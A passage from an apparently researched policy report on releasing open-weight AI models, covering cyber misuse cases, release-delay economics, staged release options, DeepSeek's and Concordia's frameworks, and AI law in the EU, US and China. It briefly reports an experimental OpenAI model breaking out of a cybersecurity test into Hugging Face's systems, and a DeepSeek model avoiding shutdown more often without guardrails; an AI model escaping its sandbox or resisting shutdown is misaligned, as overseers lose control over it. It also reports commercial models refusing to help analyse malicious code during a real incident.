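This assumes that attackers and defenders find different flaws. If they use the same model, they will probably find many of the same ones, and whoever searches first has the advantage. A program's developers can search it before they release it, which outsiders usually can't do. They lose that advantage if the fix is public for days or weeks before it reaches users.

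Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to distribute, then distributing them faster. Firefox and Chrome already send out updates every week, but the attacks in the experiment took less than two days to build. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking attackers would have the advantage, at least in the short term.

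How much public weights help defenders also depends on the alternatives. One of the most impressive defensive results so far came from a closed model. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found. Public weights add most for defenders who were not invited to use such a model, who can't send their code to another company, or whose requests closed models refuse. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry found GLM 5.2 to be the first open-weight model it could recommend for near-frontier security work.

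Kapoor and colleagues rated the added cyber risk low in 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. The first assumption has partly held, since closed labs have given selected defenders a head start. The Firefox experiment is good evidence against relying on the second. Products whose makers can find and distribute fixes quickly may well become safer, but in the meantime public weights make it easier to attack everything that is slower to update.

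### What have people done with open weights?

Sexual imagery is the clearest example of harm from public weights. By early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues had found that people were using open image models to make vast numbers of sexual images of others without their consent. Skilled people could already make such images with photo-editing software, but someone could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and share it with people who had no skill. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police.

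Closed services have caused similar harm. In January 2026, xAI restricted image editing in Grok, its closed model, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Many people could do this easily because Grok was built into the social network X. A closed model with weak safeguards may therefore do more damage than an open one that few people know how to run. But xAI could change its service once the public complained.

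Criminals have used both open-weight and closed models for fraud. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots that were offered on a criminal forum under the name WormGPT and would write fraudulent emails. One used Grok through xAI's service, and the other appeared to run on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The open weights added little in this case, since criminals could get much the same help from a closed model.

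Hackers have also used both open-weight and closed models in computer intrusions. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software that used an open-weight Qwen model to write commands for searching infected computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. Four months later, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few.

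The evidence from 2026 is often less specific. The Next Web reports that in May Google confirmed the first known case of a criminal using AI to find an unknown software flaw and then attack people with it, but the report does not identify the model. In June, a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM 5.2 to help them, which suggests interest in the model but does not link it to a particular attack.

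These cases are too few to show which kind of model criminals use more. Bengio and colleagues conclude that misuse of AI for scams, blackmail and sexual imagery is well documented, but that there is still limited data on how common and serious it is.

### Why misuse of downloaded models is hard to see

Anthropic could investigate the attacks on 30 organisations because the hackers' requests passed through its servers. It could read the requests, ban the accounts and warn the victims. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, the model's developer would have had no record of the requests.

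Investigators can still learn about some cases in other ways. The malicious software in Ukraine sent its requests to a model on Hugging Face, and its code contained the instructions for the model. Police may find a model on a suspect's computer, or criminals may boast about their methods. Investigators are unlikely to get such evidence if a careful attacker uses a model privately and then deletes it.

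Suppose criminals use closed models in 1,000 attacks and open-weight models in another 1,000. If providers detect and report 20% of the attacks with closed models, and investigators identify the model in 1% of the attacks with open ones, the public will hear about 200 attacks with closed models and 10 with open ones. Criminals would seem to use closed models 20 times as often, although they used both equally. A small number of reports about open weights is therefore weak evidence that they are safe. It isn't evidence of a large hidden problem either, because there would also be few reports if misuse were rare.

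No known attack using AI has caused mass casualties, and a very large attack would be hard to miss, whichever model the attackers had used. This is some reassurance about the models people have had so far, but the most capable open-weight models are only months old. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats such an attack as a credible concern and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one might happen.

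Victims of ordinary fraud may report the money they lost, but neither they nor the police can normally tell whether an AI model wrote the message that tricked them, let alone whether someone had downloaded the model.

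## Which release options lie between open and closed, and who decides?

Investigators may learn about the misuse of a downloaded model late or never, so a developer has to judge most of the danger before it publishes the weights. Because it can never take published weights back but can still release a closed model later, it has a reason to wait even if the model is probably safe, though waiting also has disadvantages.

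### When is it worth waiting?

Suppose each month of delay costs people *b* in lost benefits. If the developer waits *m* months, it has a chance *q* of discovering that the release would cause a harm *H*, in which case it can repair the model or keep it closed. On average, waiting pays when

*q* × *H* > *m* × *b*

If a strong programming model would be worth $100 million a month to the people who download it, delaying its release for three months of testing costs $300 million. The delay is still worthwhile if the testing has a 5% chance of revealing that criminals could use the model for attacks costing $10 billion, because waiting then avoids an expected loss of $500 million.

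A small translation model might be worth $20 million a month, so delaying its release by three months for testing would cost $60 million. If testing has a 1% chance of revealing a $1 billion harm, it avoids only $10 million of harm on average, and the developer should publish now.

Testing often finds the most serious problems early, so a shorter delay can be better. Suppose the programming model's 5% consists of 3% in the first month, 1.5% in the second and 0.5% in the third.

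| Delay | Expected harm avoided | Cost of the delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $300 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| 2 months | $450 million | $200 million | $250 million |
| 3 months | $500 million | $300 million | $200 million |

The third month costs $100 million and avoids only $50 million of harm, so the developer should publish after two.

Nobody knows *q* or *H* this precisely, but developers do discover things they did not expect. Z.AI trained GLM 5.3 to find software flaws, and the model also became much better at exploiting them. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, this improvement was unintended, and the model's score on a test of building attacks rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The formula also ignores that defenders can fix flaws during the delay, which would reduce *H* even if the developer discovered nothing.

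Delaying release prevents less harm if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, because criminals can use that one instead. If there is a 60% chance of this, a two-month delay avoids $180 million of harm instead of $450 million. But users could switch to the rival's model too, so the cost of the delay falls from $200 million to $80 million. Waiting is still worthwhile, but the net gain shrinks from $250 million to $100 million.

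A developer loses customers and attention if its users move to a rival, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a dangerous release. The developer therefore has a reason to publish too early, especially when it expects competition.

### Options short of full release

| Option | What outsiders still get | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after a fixed delay | All the benefits of open weights, but later | Everything until publication |
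| A smaller or filtered model | Private use, fine-tuning and research with a less capable model | The complete model |
| Weights for vetted researchers | Research on how the model works | Who takes part, and the weights too if the work stays on its computers |
| Early use by selected defenders | Repairs to software before criminals have the model | Access, monitoring and withdrawal |

Z.AI combined three of these release options when it announced GLM 5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety work and let selected security partners use the model in controlled settings. In the meantime, it published the weights of a smaller version, GLM 5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that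 Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no other Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

Two weeks is enough time for some tests and urgent repairs, but the security teams Anthropic selected had Mythos Preview for about two months before the public could use it as Fable. A longer delay reduces the benefits of a release as well as the risk. If a company waits six months and its rivals publish equally capable weights after four, its own release will add little benefit or risk.

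A fixed date also commits the developer before it knows what the tests will find. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes starting with a monitored service and widening access only when the evidence supports it, perhaps never reaching open weights. This is safer than a fixed date if the developer judges the evidence honestly. But users can't plan around an unknown date, and a company could describe a commercial delay as a safety measure.

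A smaller model is safer but somewhat less useful. A filtered model can keep more of its general ability, but only if the developer can separate the dangerous abilities from the rest, which is harder for hacking than for biology. Alibaba and Tencent still recently announced measures to make their advanced models less able to carry out cyberattacks, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

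Access for vetted researchers preserves much of the scientific value of open weights. Thinking Machines cites research showing that a model's refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of its answer, which outsiders found because they could study weights directly. But the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed how easily weights can get out once a developer sends out copies.

A developer can avoid this by letting researchers run their work on its computers. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker, in which customers choose the data and write the training procedure but never receive the weights. The company can watch for misuse and cut off access. It says this captures most of the benefits of openness, but customers have to send it their data and can still lose the service. Fine-tuning also allows more misuse than an ordinary chat service.

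Someone also has to decide which researchers get access. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, says some providers give special access to people studying defence, but academics studying attacks find it much harder to get (quoted in Hall, 2026, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*).

Early access for defenders has a similar weakness, because the developer can't know in advance who will need it. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used Z.AI's GLM 5.2. OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting software. That helps established security teams, but a small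 company that discovers an intruder may not have time to register.

### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it decides which models to release. 程 (2026) describes it in detail in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek says it will continue to publish weights, but it now approves the weights and the online service separately. Some models may therefore be available on DeepSeek's website but not for download.

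According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, DeepSeek considers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. For each, its evaluators assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release reduce the risk enough. They also test candidates for open release without service-level safeguards.

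The evaluators then compare the model with other companies' models and give it a separate level in each area. A model with ordinary overall scores could still be at the highest level in biology.

| Level | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | An ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards that preferably last after release, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
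| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, a written internal record of it, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) explains.

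The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and from its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) adds that the committee can invite outside experts, but DeepSeek is still judging its own models. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek keeps its safety evaluators separate from the team that manages releases. However, the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the margin, so outsiders would have trouble checking whether it was large enough.

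A model's level can also fall without the model becoming safer. Weights that are L3 today will be L2 once a better closed model appears, and L1 once a rival publishes stronger weights. DeepSeek limits this problem by applying red lines at L2 and L3 and by recording both a release's marginal risk and its contribution to cumulative risk. But L1 requires no red-line analysis, so if the strongest open-weight model is already too dangerous, DeepSeek could publish one nearly as dangerous after an ordinary assessment.

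On 4 December, 观察者网 noticed that the policy file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, although other people had saved copies. ChinaTechNews still described the policy as current on 5 December and did not mention the removal. DeepSeek has not publicly explained it. The company may be correcting the document or reconsidering the policy, so outsiders can't be sure that these rules will apply to its next release.

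### How other developers decide

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 classifies models by the risk they pose, without ranking them against competitors.

| Zone | Decision |
|---|---|
| Green: broadly acceptable risk, even after people modify the model | Publish the weights |
| Yellow: tolerable risk with safeguards | Release in stages or to selected users |
| Red: unacceptable risk | Suspend the release |

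Tse and colleagues set the boundaries by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what an expert could make it do, and how well society could cope with the harm. A model that is unacceptable this year could therefore become acceptable after hospitals and banks improve their defences. The framework sets no numerical limits, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

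Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold for treating an ability as dangerous should be lower for an open-weight model than for a closed service, because a closed provider can refuse to serve some people, while anyone can download published weights. A professional team can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards and republish it, so that even people with no technical skill can use the modified version.

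The framework omits loss of control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. In Concordia's own test that month, DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided shutdown more often without guardrails, which gives some reason to doubt their view. That evidence is weak, but including the risk, as DeepSeek does, is more cautious.

American developers follow no common standard. Before publishing the weights of its Inkling models, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to process images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make dangerous abilities easier to use. But it has not yet said what evidence would make it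 stop a release, and it expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

OpenAI also tested gpt-oss before publishing it by making it as dangerous as it could, but it compared the result with a fixed limit as well as with other models. Meta has been less open about its decisions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. They want developers to publish a model's weights only after showing that the model is safe enough. When one company decides that a model is too dangerous to publish, another can publish a similar one after very little testing.

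### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and from supplying information to companies that build on the models. These developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers must test such models, protect them from cyberattacks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

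Compute is a crude way to identify dangerous models. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 is much more capable, but Epoch AI estimates that its training used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

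The Commission's guidelines also deny the exemption to models whose licences require some commercial users to get separate permission, so Kimi K3 and Amazon's Ergo probably do not qualify. If a model proves dangerous, the Commission can order its developer to withdraw it, but existing copies of open weights would remain in use. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice therefore focuses on documentation, safeguards before release, and warnings to the companies that use the model.

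The United States has no comparable law. President Biden ordered safety standards and reporting for advanced models in 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) says the Energy Department promotes open weights through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. But in August, Axios reported that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate them.

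Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Any bills still pending will lapse before then. The AI policy publication Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court could order a closed service to shut down at any time, but it could stop open weights from spreading only if it acted before publication. Anthropic has said it will revise a different part of the draft, on state laws.

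China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say they deal mostly with matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Export controls that the commerce ministry proposed on 16 October 2026 could affect the release of weights more directly. They would cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. Existing Kimi and DeepSeek weights should therefore be exempt, but a developer might need a licence to publish a new model. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, but adopting the draft could still give it a way to stop a particular release.

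### Why one country's restrictions have limited effect

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. The capability figures support his view. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is weaker than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an American ban on publishing weights would have left the stronger model available.

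A Chinese ban would have lengthened the gap more, by 84 days if Ergo had then been the best model left. That is useful time for defenders, but it is short. The effect might grow later, because American developers also train on the outputs of Chinese models, and some of their progress would slow without those outputs. France's Mistral could still publish weights whatever the United States and China decided.

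One country's restrictions matter most when its own developers are ahead. American companies keep their strongest models closed, and if they published the weights at release, the gap between open and closed models would disappear. A rule keeping those weights private would preserve the few months defenders now have, but it would not stop developers in other countries from catching up.

Hedlin wants the United States to compete with safer open-weight models of its own. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose models met specified standards for performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. He argues that this would also help negotiations with China. If the United States had no frontier open-weight models, China might see American proposals to limit them as an attempt to hurt its industry.

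The money would also increase the supply of powerful weights, and developers do not yet know how to make safeguards last after release. The government would have to set a safety standard strict enough to keep some models private, even after their developers had spent billions of dollars on them. China would need a similar standard for an agreement to work. Otherwise, an American developer could withhold a dangerous model, and a Chinese company could publish an equally capable one a few months later.
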